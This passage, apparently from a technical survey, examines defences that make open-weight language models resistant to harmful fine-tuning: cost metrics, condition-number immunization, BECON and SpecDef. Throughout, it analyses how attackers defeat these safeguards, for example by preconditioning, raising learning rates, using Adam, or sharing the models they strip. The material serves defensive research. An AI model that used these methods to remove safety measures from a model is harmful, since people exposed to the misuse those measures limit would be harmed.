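In the experiment by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, the filtered model took 150 steps to exceed 60% accuracy on the training questions and the unfiltered one took 125, so the multiplier was 1.2. When the researchers rescaled the filtered model's query and key weights before training, it also took 125 steps, and the multiplier fell to 1.

An attack can still be cheap when the multiplier is large. If a defence raises the price from ten cents to $10, the multiplier is 100, but almost anyone can afford the attack. The multiplier also has no finite value when the undefended model already meets the threshold. Maiwald and colleagues count a filtered protein model as recovered when it performs as well as the unfiltered model of the same size. The unfiltered model meets that standard without any fine-tuning, so calculating the multiplier would mean dividing by zero.

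The other comparison is with the ceiling on any recovery cost:

$$\text{from-scratch share} = \frac{\text{recovery cost of the defended model}}{\text{from-scratch cost}}.$$

The share can't exceed 1. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their model on 550 billion tokens. The table compares that pretraining with their attack, applying the formula, utilization and price from the worked example to both.

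| Unit | Attack | Pretraining | Attack as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | about 10,000 | 131,130 | 7.6% |
| Tokens | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.055% |
| Compute | $1.3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs | 0.055% |
| Money | $42 | $75,000 | 0.055% |

The share in steps is much larger because a pretraining batch held 4.2 million tokens, while a batch in the attack held about 33,000. All the text in the attack would fill only 73 pretraining batches. The pretraining run was somewhat more efficient than the table assumes. O'Brien and colleagues put it at 15,632 GPU-hours, or about $63,000 at $4 per GPU-hour.

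These figures measure the size of the attack, which may differ from the amount of training needed for recovery. O'Brien and colleagues say the filtered model withstood 305 million tokens of training, while Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million as the most that recovery requires. If the model had not fully recovered by then, recovery with this attack method would take more than 0.055% of the training needed from scratch.

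The share can differ widely between attacks with similar prices. For their largest protein model, with 3 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues put recovery at no more than $24 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, or just under $80, about twice the price of the attack on the language model. But the protein model was pretrained on only 315 billion tokens, and recovery took up to 1.3 billion, so the share was up to 0.4%, more than seven times the language model's.

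Rathi and Radford report the compute needed for recovery as a share of pretraining compute, and find that this share falls as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues find that the tokens needed, as a share of pretraining tokens, rise with model size. Differences in pretraining data may explain part of the disagreement. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, which increases the denominator, while Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every size. The share can therefore fall even as the absolute amount of compute needed for recovery rises, and a developer needs to know both.

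Rathi and Radford's best-known number is a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown", meaning that their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute. This measures the gap in the model's medical knowledge at release. It is not an attack cost, because it doesn't give the amount of fine-tuning needed to close that gap.

The from-scratch cost also depends on what the attacker lacks. If a safeguard only makes a model refuse, an attacker can instead take a published model that has had pretraining but no safety training and teach it to follow instructions. *Token Buncher* estimates that this takes hundreds to thousands of GPU-hours. Comparing the cost of breaking a refusal safeguard with the full cost of pretraining would therefore make the safeguard look far weaker than comparing it with the cost of this alternative.

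### One attacker can pay for everyone

Recovery cost covers producing an altered model once. The attacker can then publish the weights, and everyone else only has to download them. An attack that costs $100,000 works out to $100 per user if 1,000 people use the result. The attacker can share the prepared dataset just as easily.

An attacker who used LoRA can publish only the added weights, which anyone who has the original model can add to it. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, an addition of 1% has 69 million parameters and takes up about 140 megabytes at two bytes each.

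A safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove stops someone with $1,000 only as long as nobody with $100,000 removes it and shares the resulting model. The cost of removal therefore has to exceed the budget of the best-funded party that might publish an altered copy, even if that party has no harmful plans. Hobbyists, for example, may remove a safeguard because it interferes with ordinary fine-tuning, and then post the model.

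The developer has no reliable way to stop this because, as Hossain and colleagues point out, people redistribute and adapt open-weight models without oversight. To avoid contributing to the problem, Zloczower and colleagues did not release their attacked models, and Maiwald and colleagues also withheld their fine-tuning code and the filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues, whose models are well below the state of the art, published the unfiltered version alongside the filtered ones so that others could study the effect of filtering. Anyone who wants the missing knowledge at that level of capability can therefore download the unfiltered model instead of attacking a filtered one.

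An attacker may not share the altered model, since someone planning a serious crime has reasons to keep it secret. A copy trained for one kind of harm may also be of little use for another. A high recovery cost can delay the first public copy, which gives others time to prepare. But once a usable copy is public, the original recovery cost no longer protects against anyone who can find it.

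## Theorems on condition numbers and the speed of fine-tuning

A certificate must depend on some property of the released model that limits how fast an attacker can train it. One candidate is the shape of the attacker's loss, because gradient descent can be slow when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. A developer could try to give the loss this shape on harmful data and a more even shape on harmless data.

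### Curvature and the condition number

Take a model with only two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(w_1, w_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lambda_1 w_1^2 + \lambda_2 w_2^2\right).$$

The loss is lowest when both weights are zero. Its gradient has components $\lambda_1 w_1$ and $\lambda_2 w_2$, where the curvatures $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ measure how quickly the gradient changes as each weight moves. With $\lambda_1 = 10$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$, the loss forms a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor.

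The Hessian is the matrix of all the second derivatives of the loss. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. In this example,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}} = \frac{10}{1} = 10.$$

In a larger model, the steepest and flattest directions usually combine many weights, so the Hessian also has nonzero entries off the diagonal. If the loss is bowl-shaped, the singular values are still the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions.

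One step of gradient descent multiplies $w_1$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_1$ and $w_2$ by $1 - \eta\lambda_2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta$ is above $2/\lambda_1 = 0.2$, $w_1$ overshoots zero by more each time and the loss grows. The steep direction therefore limits the learning rate, which makes progress in the flat direction slow. At $\eta = 0.1$, $w_1$ reaches zero in one step, while $w_2$ shrinks by a tenth per step. If $\lambda_1$ were 1,000, bringing $w_1$ to zero in one step would require a learning rate of 0.001, and $w_2$ would shrink by only a thousandth per step.

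### The classical convergence bound

A standard theorem covers any loss that is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some positive number $\sigma_{\min}$ in every direction and at every point. If the curvature is also never above $\sigma_{\max}$, gradient descent with a learning rate of $1/\sigma_{\max}$ satisfies

$$\|\theta_t - \theta^*\|^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta^*\|^2,$$

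where $\theta_0$ are the starting weights, $\theta_t$ the weights after $t$ steps and $\theta^*$ the weights with the lowest loss. To guarantee a hundredfold reduction in squared distance, $t$ must be at least

$$\frac{\ln 100}{-\ln(1 - 1/\kappa)},$$

which comes to 44 steps for $\kappa = 10$ and 4,603 for $\kappa = 1{,}000$.

The theorem's step count is higher than necessary. In the two-weight example with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, each step multiplies the squared distance by at most $0.999^2$, so 2,302 steps are enough from any starting point. The theorem's learning rate can also be improved. Bubeck's *Convex Optimization* (2014) shows that a rate of $2/(\sigma_{\min} + \sigma_{\max})$ replaces $\kappa$ in the step count with $(\kappa + 1)/4$. For $\kappa = 1{,}000$, that cuts the guaranteed number to about 1,150.

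### A definition of immunity for linear models

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition of an immunized model on this theorem. In the paper's model, a feature extractor, here a square matrix $\theta$, turns an input $x$ into features $\theta^\top x$, and a linear layer $w$ turns the features into a prediction. The attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and trains a new $w$, which is called linear probing.

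Let the rows of $X_H$ be the harmful inputs and let $Y$ contain the outputs the attacker wants. The attacker minimizes $\|X_H \theta w - Y\|^2$. Apart from a constant factor, which cancels in the condition number, the Hessian for $w$ is

$$H_H(\theta) = \theta^\top K_H\, \theta, \qquad K_H = X_H^\top X_H.$$

The matrix $K_H$ measures how widely the harmful inputs spread in each direction. The developer can't change it but can choose $\theta$. The pretraining data, which stands for harmless use, has its own matrix $K_P$. In this setting a model is immunized if

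$$\kappa(\theta^\top K_H\,\theta) \gg \kappa(K_H), \qquad \kappa(\theta^\top K_P\,\theta) \le \kappa(K_P),$$

and if the model can still perform the pretraining task about as well as before. Harmful training must become worse conditioned than training directly on the raw inputs, and harmless training must not. Any invertible $\theta$ meets the performance condition exactly, because it loses no information about the input.

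To find such a $\theta$, Zheng and colleagues minimize the pretraining loss plus two penalties, called regularizers. For a full-rank matrix $S$ whose squared singular values average $m$, these are

$$R_{\text{well}}(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma_{\max}^2 - m\right), \qquad R_{\text{ill}}(S) = \frac{1}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(m - \sigma_{\min}^2\right)}.$$

They apply $R_{\text{well}}$, which comes from earlier work, to the harmless Hessian. $R_{\text{well}}$ is zero when all the singular values are equal, so minimizing it evens out the curvature. They designed $R_{\text{ill}}$ for the harmful Hessian, and $R_{\text{ill}}$ approaches zero as the condition number goes to infinity. For singular values of 10 and 1, $m$ is 50.5, $R_{\text{well}}$ is 24.75 and $R_{\text{ill}}$ is about 0.04.

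Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough gradient step on $R_{\text{ill}}$, multiplied by the inverse of $K_H$, raises the harmful condition number if the smallest singular value is unique. A similar step on $R_{\text{well}}$ lowers the harmless condition number if the largest singular value is unique. Their algorithm takes both steps at once, together with a step on the pretraining loss, and they acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold for the combination. The proofs also don't establish how large the increase will be, so they can't be used to calculate how many steps an attack would need.

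### Why similar data leave little room

The harmful Hessian depends on the attacker's inputs but not on the labels. If the harmful and harmless tasks use the same inputs and differ only in the wanted outputs, then $K_H = K_P$ and every $\theta$ gives both tasks the same condition number, so immunization is impossible. The same is true whenever $K_H$ is a multiple of $K_P$.

Zheng and colleagues describe a wider impossibility. They argue that no $\theta$ can work if the singular vectors of the two matrices, ordered by singular value, are perfectly aligned. A small example contradicts this:

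$$K_P = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad K_H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \theta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular vectors are the same and in the same order, yet this $\theta$ lowers the harmless condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 2 to 50. The argument relies on a formula for the Hessian's singular values that is exact only when the singular vectors of $\theta$ align with those of the data.

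What limits immunization is how much the relative spread of the two datasets varies between directions. For a direction $v$, let $\rho(v) = (v^\top K_H v)/(v^\top K_P v)$ be the harmful spread divided by the harmless spread. Then, for every invertible $\theta$,

$$\kappa(\theta^\top K_H\,\theta) \le \frac{\max_v \rho(v)}{\min_v \rho(v)}\;\kappa(\theta^\top K_P\,\theta).$$

In the example, $\rho$ is 0.02 in one direction and 1 in the other, so the harmful condition number is at most 50 times the harmless one. When $K_H$ is a multiple of $K_P$, the factor is 1.

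### Results on linear models and image classifiers

Zheng and colleagues first tested linear models. On a dataset of house sales, the harmless task was to predict the lot area and the "harmful" one was to predict the sale price. They split the houses between the two tasks by zoning category. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they ran 90 experiments, one for each ordered pair of digits. They then modified two image classifiers already trained on ImageNet: ResNet18, a convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer. The harmful tasks were to identify car models and to recognize the country where a photo was taken (Country211).

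| Model and harmful task | Harmful condition number, relative to before | Harmless condition number, relative to before | ImageNet accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sale prices | 18.9 | 0.05 | – |
| Linear, MNIST digits | 6.3 | 0.15 | – |
| ResNet18, cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2%, 62.4% |
| ResNet18, countries | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2%, 65.0% |
| ViT, cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8%, 82.8% |
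| ViT, countries | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8%, 83.2% |

The regularizer for harmless data is necessary because, with $R_{\text{ill}}$ alone, the condition number rose 90-fold for sale prices but also 72-fold for lot areas.

The paper's main measure divides the change in the harmful condition number by the change in the harmless one, which gives 356 for the house data. Most of this number doesn't reflect a harder attack, because a factor of about 19 comes from making harmless training easier. Even if the number of attack steps grew in proportion to the harmful condition number, the defence multiplier would be 2.4 to 3.3 for ResNet18 and 8 to 21 for ViT.

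The estimates for the image classifiers are also rough. To save memory, Zheng and colleagues computed the condition numbers on groups of 100 images and averaged over 20 groups. A group of 100 images gives at most 100 nonzero curvatures, while the linear layer has 512 input features in ResNet18 and 768 in ViT.

Training curves show an effect in the expected direction. On the house data, the attacker's weights approached their optimum more slowly with the immunized extractor than without it, and harmless training became faster. On the car images, the immunized networks had the lowest test accuracy of the compared versions during linear probing. But the attacker used only gradient descent and never retrained the feature extractor, although anyone with the weights can retrain it.

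### What an upper bound leaves open

The classical theorem gives only an upper limit on the attacker's remaining distance from the optimum, so a large condition number doesn't prove that an attack is slow. The two-weight loss with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, trained at the theorem's learning rate (here $1/1{,}000$), shows how much the attack's speed depends on the starting point.

| Starting weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Loss at the start | Loss after one step | Steps to reduce squared distance a hundredfold |
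|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 500 | 0 | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.5 | 0.499 | 2,302 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 500.5 | 0.499 | 1,956 |

The condition number is 1,000 in every row, yet an attack that starts displaced only along the steep direction finishes in one step. The start at $(1, 1)$ shows another gap in the inference. After one step, the weights are still far from the optimum, but the loss has fallen by 99.9%. Recovery time depends on reaching a level of loss or harmfulness, so an attacker doesn't need to reach the exact optimum.

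Optimization theory has lower bounds on the number of steps. *Lectures on optimization* (2026) gives one for methods that move only along gradients they have already computed. If the number of weights is large enough, then for any pair of curvature limits and any starting point, there is a loss within those limits on which every such method is slow. According to *On Lower and Upper Bounds in Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* (2014), a bound of this type applies as long as the number of gradient evaluations is below half the number of weights, a condition that fine-tuning a language model meets. The theorem establishes only that some hard loss exists, so a developer would have to show that the released model's harmful loss is one of the hard ones.

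The lower bound is also much smaller than the step count for plain gradient descent. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) explains that gradient descent's worst-case step count grows with $\kappa$, while the lower bound grows with $\sqrt{\kappa}$. For $\kappa = 1{,}000$, the bound is roughly 70 steps for a hundredfold reduction in excess loss, ignoring constant factors. Accelerated methods, which reuse information from earlier steps, come close to this bound.

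An attacker can also change the condition number through a change of coordinates, called preconditioning. Replacing $w_1$ with $u = \sqrt{1{,}000}\,w_1$ turns the loss into $\tfrac{1}{2}(u^2 + w_2^2)$, which has a condition number of 1. Gradient descent on $u$ and $w_2$ with a learning rate of 1 then reaches the optimum in one step from any starting point.

Preconditioning is easy against the defence by Zheng and colleagues, because the attacker trains only a linear layer. The pseudo-code that Zheng and colleagues published includes a layer that preconditions by multiplying its gradient by the inverse of its input's covariance matrix. They use it to train the defence, but an attacker could use it to train $w$. With squared error, the attacker could also skip gradient descent and find the best $w$ directly by solving a system of 79 equations for the house data or 768 for ViT. In the fully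 linear case, the attacker could more simply discard $\theta$ and train on the raw inputs, which restores the original condition number and brings the multiplier back to 1.

Even plain gradient descent can overcome a bad condition number if the attacker varies the learning rate. In the two-weight example, a step with $\eta = 1$ from $(1, 1)$ moves the weights to $(-999, 0)$ and raises the loss to about 499 million. A second step with $\eta = 1/1{,}000$ brings both weights to zero. *On Lower and Upper Bounds in Smooth Strongly Convex Optimization* notes that a loss of this quadratic form in $d$ weights can be minimized exactly within $d + 1$ iterations, whatever its condition number. That is a small number of iterations for a linear layer but far too many for an attack on billions of weights.

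### Lower bounds that include the gradient

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* accepts the objection to the upper bound and tries to fill the gap. Its analysis keeps the strongly convex loss and plain gradient descent, and allows any constant learning rate below $2/\sigma_{\max}$. Let $e_t = \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*)$ be the excess loss after $t$ steps. For $\kappa > 2$ and learning rates of at least $\eta_0 = 1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$, the proof establishes that one step leaves at least

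$$e_{t+1} \ge \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^3 e_t - c\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2, \qquad c = (1 - \kappa^{-2})(\eta - \eta_0).$$

A similar inequality covers lower rates. The right-hand side is large when $\kappa$ is large and the gradient is small. A developer who wants harmful training to be slow should therefore aim for both by releasing the model on a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is high but almost flat.

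The paper applies the inequality repeatedly to get a bound for many steps, but the printed theorem omits the gradient at the released weights. Its sum starts at step 1, while the proof requires it to start at step 0. This omission makes the theorem false. For the start at $(1, 0)$, the printed theorem gives a lower bound of 498.5 on the excess loss after one step, but the true value is zero. With the term restored, the bound is about $-500$, which is correct but uninformative because excess loss is never negative.

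The corrected bound still isn't a certificate, because it contains the gradient at every point along the attack, and the developer can measure only the first. Under the same assumptions, a simpler argument does give a number that depends on the released weights. Because the loss is convex, one step can lower it by at most $\eta\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2$, and at these learning rates the gradient never grows from one step to the next. An attacker who needs to lower the loss by $\Delta$ therefore needs at least

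$$\frac{\Delta}{\eta\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\|^2}$$

steps. From $(0, 1)$ with $\eta = 1/1{,}000$, lowering the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 takes at least 400 steps by this formula, and 805 in fact. From $(1, 0)$, where the gradient is 1,000 times as long, the formula gives less than one step for a reduction of 400.

On a strongly convex loss, the excess loss is at most $\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)\|^2/(2\sigma_{\min})$, so a plateau far above the optimum is possible only if $\sigma_{\min}$ is very small. Together with the limit on the learning rate, this bound means the formula can guarantee at most $\kappa/4$ steps against an attacker who may choose any constant rate below $2/\sigma_{\max}$. If the condition number is 1,000, the formula can guarantee at most 250 steps, and the exact number depends on the gradient at release.

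### BECON on language models

BECON, the defence from *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds loss terms for the plateau and the condition number. For the plateau, it computes the gradient on harmful examples, moves the weights a fixed short distance along the attacker's path, and penalizes the resulting fall in harmful loss. The penalty gives the most weight to examples whose loss changes most.

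Computing the condition number of a language model's Hessian is infeasible, so BECON uses a substitute. It splits each batch of 16 harmful examples into four groups and computes a gradient for each group. It then pushes the longest of the four gradients to become longer and the shortest to become shorter. The justification is that these lengths bound the largest and smallest nonzero singular values of an approximate Hessian built from the four gradients. But a matrix built from four gradients has at most four nonzero singular values, so its smallest one gives little information about the flattest directions among millions of trainable weights. The paper checked the trend in the true condition number only on a single LoRA module of a 600-million-parameter model, where it increased.

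The attack in the main open-weight test trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA on harmful question-answer pairs only. The model then answered 699 malicious questions, and the harmful score is the percentage of its answers that an automated classifier flagged as unsafe. The table compares BECON with TAR, RepNoise (the defence from *Representation Noising*) and Booster. Booster limits how far one harmful step lowers the harmful loss but has no term for the condition number.

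| Passes over the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | Booster | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 24.3 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 51.9 | 52.5 |

At these settings, BECON and Booster delay the attack about equally. The comparison provides no evidence that the condition-number term adds resistance against a longer attack. RepNoise's results also vary widely with the random seed. In three runs, its score after 20 passes was 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON's stayed between 24.6 and 27.5.

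The attacker can also raise the learning rate instead of training for longer. With five passes and a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, BECON's harmful score was 1.0. At $10^{-4}$, it was 47.9 after the same number of passes, close to the score after 50 passes at the lower rate. The tenfold increase in the learning rate saved the attacker about nine tenths of the compute. The tables for these attacks include no undefended model, so they can't be used to calculate a defence multiplier. The harmful score also doesn't measure whether the attacked models kept their general abilities.

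In a separate test, the attacker updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, and BECON's score stayed below 6. The attacker trained on 100 examples for at most five passes, or about 35 steps in batches of 16. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues needed 40 to 293 steps to reach their harmfulness threshold on an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, so 35 steps may be too few to reveal much about any defence.

The paper also added BECON's terms to an unlearning method called NPO, applied to the biology questions in WMDP. After relearning on 60 examples, the model with NPO alone answered 63% of the questions correctly, and the one with BECON's terms answered 36%. With batches of four, one pass over 60 examples takes only 15 steps.

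Other experiments simulated a company that fine-tunes models for customers, one of whom hides 200 harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset of 1,000. These experiments separate the effects of BECON's parts, but they don't measure the resistance of open-weight models, because the company rather than the attacker chooses the training settings.

| Defence of Llama-2-7B before fine-tuning | Harmful score, film reviews | Harmful score, news topics | Harmful score, school mathematics |
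|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Method of Zheng and colleagues, adapted | 38.6 | 38.0 | 27.8 |
| BECON, condition-number terms only | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| BECON, complete | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

The adapted method of Zheng and colleagues gave no protection. BECON's condition-number terms accounted for most of the protection on two tasks and little of it on the third. Even this result doesn't isolate the effect of curvature, because the terms act by changing the lengths of gradients, and one of them directly shortens a harmful gradient.

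Protection made the model somewhat less useful to ordinary users. Compared with the non-immunized model, BECON lowered accuracy on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, from 76.3% to 71.7%. Accuracy after fine-tuning fell from 18.2% to 16.0% on school mathematics but rose on news topics.

### Assumptions that language models break

Strong convexity is the first assumption to fail, because a strongly convex loss has exactly one optimum and fine-tuning losses have many. In LoRA, doubling the matrix $B$ and halving $A$ leaves their product unchanged, so every optimum with a nonzero product lies on a curve of equally good ones. The curvature along that curve is zero, so $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero, the condition number is infinite, and the classical theorem no longer guarantees any progress. Full fine-tuning has the same problem, because the query and key weights of an attention layer can be rescaled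 in opposite directions without changing the output.

Without convexity, the condition number can even be better where training stalls than where it succeeds. In the model by Rosati, Carbo and colleagues with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$, gradient descent never moves from $a = b = 0$. Yet both singular values of the Hessian there are 1, so $\kappa = 1$, the best possible value for training. At $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, where one step solves the task, $\kappa$ is about 2.6. The example also shows a weakness of plateaus as a defence, since an attacker can leave this one by overwriting a single number.

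The theorems also assume plain gradient descent on the full dataset. Attackers usually train on small batches with an optimizer such as Adam, which divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. When the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights, as in the two-weight example, this division removes much of the difference between them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* leaves extending the theorems to random batches for future work, and its attacks on language models use AdamW, a variant of Adam.

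The limit on the learning rate also restricts the attacker, but nothing enforces it. It rules out the two-step attack, which uses rates of 1 and $1/1{,}000$. In the BECON experiments, a rate 100 times the default did not stop the attack, and the harmful score reached 54.5 after five passes. The theoretical threshold of $2/\sigma_{\max}$ does not apply directly with AdamW.

Developers therefore cannot base a guarantee for language models on the smallest curvature. The largest curvature still restricts an attacker who uses plain gradient descent, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues raise it by changing the weight matrices directly.

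## Slowing training through the weight matrices, and what undoing it costs

A developer can make a model's loss much steeper without changing any of its answers. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues used this fact to build a defence called SpecDef, which enlarges parts of a few weight matrices so that ordinary fine-tuning either makes almost no progress or ruins the model. They also prove that an informed attacker can reverse such changes, and they measured the resources needed to do so.

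### Why a steep loss needs a small learning rate

The theory behind SpecDef uses the smoothness constant $L$, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move:

$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) - \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')\| \le L\,\|\theta - \theta'\| \quad \text{for all } \theta, \theta'.$$

$L$ is at least as large as the Hessian's largest singular value at any point. In the earlier example with curvatures of 1,000 and 1, $L$ is 1,000. Unlike the condition number, $L$ does not depend on the flattest direction, so it remains useful when some curvatures are zero. For neural networks, however, $L$ is finite only within a limited region. In the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$, for example, the curvature along $a$ is $b^2$, which has no upper limit.

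If the loss is smooth, one step of gradient descent satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{t+1}) \le \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \eta\left(1 - \frac{L\eta}{2}\right)\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\|^2.$$

The term $L\eta/2$ accounts for the change in slope during the step. The guaranteed decrease in loss is largest at $\eta = 1/L$ and reaches zero at $2/L$, so if $L$ is 10,000 times larger, the learning rate needs to be 10,000 times smaller.

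Rosati, Zeng and colleagues aim to push the highest stable learning rate below about $10^{-6}$, where many language models stop learning, so that any rate an attacker chooses is either too high for stable training or too low for the model to learn. They considered two other ways to slow training. One is to place the model in a poor local minimum that gradient descent cannot leave, but finding such a point is computationally intractable. The other is to move the weights far from any solution to the harmful task, but pretrained weights already lie close to solutions for many tasks.

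### What the step counts establish

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues give two formulas that link $L$ to the number of steps $k$. Let $D$ be the distance from the released weights to a point where the gradient is zero. The first formula is for gradient descent on a smooth loss, where success means reaching a gradient norm of at most $\epsilon$. The second is for Nesterov's accelerated method on a smooth convex loss, where success means coming within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss.

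$$\text{gradient descent:}\quad k \ge \frac{L^2D^2}{\epsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{Nesterov:}\quad k \ge \sqrt{\frac{2LD^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

The paper's appendix calls both of these lower bounds, but the proofs establish that this many steps are enough. For gradient descent, the proof adds up the guaranteed fall in loss over $k$ steps. The total can't exceed the loss there was to remove, so at least one gradient along the way must be short:

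$$\min_{i<k}\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2 \le \frac{2L\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}(\theta^*))}{k} \le \frac{L^2D^2}{k}.$$

Once $k$ reaches $L^2D^2/\epsilon^2$, the right-hand side is at most $\epsilon^2$ and the method has succeeded, though it may have done so much earlier. For example, with curvatures of 1,000 and 1 and a start at $(1, 0)$, the first formula gives a million steps for $\epsilon = 1$ and the second gives 447 steps for $\epsilon = 0.01$, but both methods reach the optimum in one step at a learning rate of $1/1{,}000$.

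Rosati, Zeng and colleagues describe Nesterov's rate as the best that any gradient-based method can achieve. Like the lower bound in the previous section, this holds only for the hardest losses. Raising $L$ therefore delays the point by which an attack is sure to have succeeded, but neither formula guarantees a minimum number of steps that an attack must take.

The formulas also give different estimates of how much a developer gains. If $L$ rises 10,000-fold and nothing else changes, the step count rises 100-million-fold for gradient descent and 100-fold for Nesterov's method. The gradient descent figure is too high even as an estimate of how many steps would be sufficient. SpecDef leaves the starting loss unchanged, so the middle expression in the proof, which depends on that loss, grows only 10,000-fold.

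### From a weight matrix to the Hessian

To raise $L$ on purpose, the developer needs to know how the curvature depends on the weights. In a network with three weights in a row, the output is $w_3 w_2 w_1 x$. The second derivative of this output with respect to $w_1$ and $w_3$ is $w_2 x$, so doubling $w_2$ doubles that derivative.

In a larger network, the second derivatives for a pair of layers form a block of the Hessian, and some blocks contain another layer's weight matrix $W$ as a factor. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues write such a block as $AWC$, where $A$ and $C$ depend on the data, the activations and the other layers. The largest singular value of the whole Hessian is at least that of any block, which leads to the bound

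$$\sigma_{\max}(H) \ge \sigma_i(A)\;\sigma_{\max}(W)\;\sigma_j(C)\,\cos\phi_1\cos\phi_2.$$

Here $\sigma_i(A)$ and $\sigma_j(C)$ are singular values of the outer factors, and the developer may choose the $i$ and $j$ that give the highest bound. The angles $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ measure how well the main directions of the three matrices line up. If the rest of the right-hand side is positive and stays fixed, the developer can make the curvature arbitrarily large by increasing $\sigma_{\max}(W)$.

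The inequality gives a lower bound on curvature, not on training steps, and the bound weakens as the angles between the directions grow. In a numerical check of the inequality on small random matrices, the bound equalled the true value of 2.79 when the directions coincided. At 72 degrees it was 0.86, while the true value was 2.56, and at 90 degrees it was zero. SpecDef enlarges several singular values per matrix partly to improve the chance that one of the corresponding directions lines up.

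Feed-forward, convolutional and attention layers all have suitable blocks. Linear regression does not, because its Hessian depends only on the input data.

The proof also replaces the Hessian of the loss with the Hessian of the network's output. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues justify this for a model that is still far from fitting the attacker's data, but acknowledge that another term can dominate near the end of training. The link is therefore best supported at the start of an attack.

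The method is cheap because the developer only has to decompose a few weight matrices and never computes the Hessian itself.

### How SpecDef changes the model

SpecDef starts from the singular value decomposition $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits a matrix into directions and the factors, called singular values, by which it stretches them. The developer multiplies the largest few singular values by a number $\alpha$ and inserts a new layer that divides by $\alpha$ in the same directions, so everything after the new layer receives the same numbers as before. The standard setup scales the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. The procedure takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter open-weight model.

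To see how this slows training, suppose a model has two outputs, each equal to its own weight of 0.5, and the attacker wants both to be 1. With squared error and a learning rate of 1, gradient descent reaches both targets in one step. The developer then applies SpecDef to the first output with $\alpha = 1{,}000$. The first weight becomes 500, followed by a compensating weight of 0.001. The second stays at 0.5, followed by a compensating weight of 1.

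The curvature along the first compensating weight is now $500^2 = 250{,}000$, so gradient descent is unstable above a learning rate of about 0.000008. At half that rate, the first output still reaches 1 in a single step, so an attacker who needed only that output would not be slowed. The second output, which the developer did not change, needs more than 100,000 steps to cover half the distance to its target. Inflating the first direction slows the second because it limits the learning rate.

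Adam weakens this effect because it adjusts for the size of the gradient. Its first update moves every weight by about $\eta$, which changes the first output by about $500\eta$. The learning rate therefore has to fall as $1/\alpha$, rather than as $1/\alpha^2$ with plain gradient descent. This fits Rosati, Zeng and colleagues' rule of thumb for choosing the multiplier, which is to start at one divided by the lowest learning rate at which the model can learn. If that rate is $10^{-6}$, the starting multiplier is $\alpha = 10^6$.

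They then adjust the multiplier by testing a range of settings, a process they call "certification". This covers only the attacks that the developer tries, so it does not prove a bound.

*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, describes an earlier version of the method that aimed to lock the model against training on any task. SpecDef also makes harmless fine-tuning fail along with harmful fine-tuning, though the released model remains as useful as before.

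### Tests on language models

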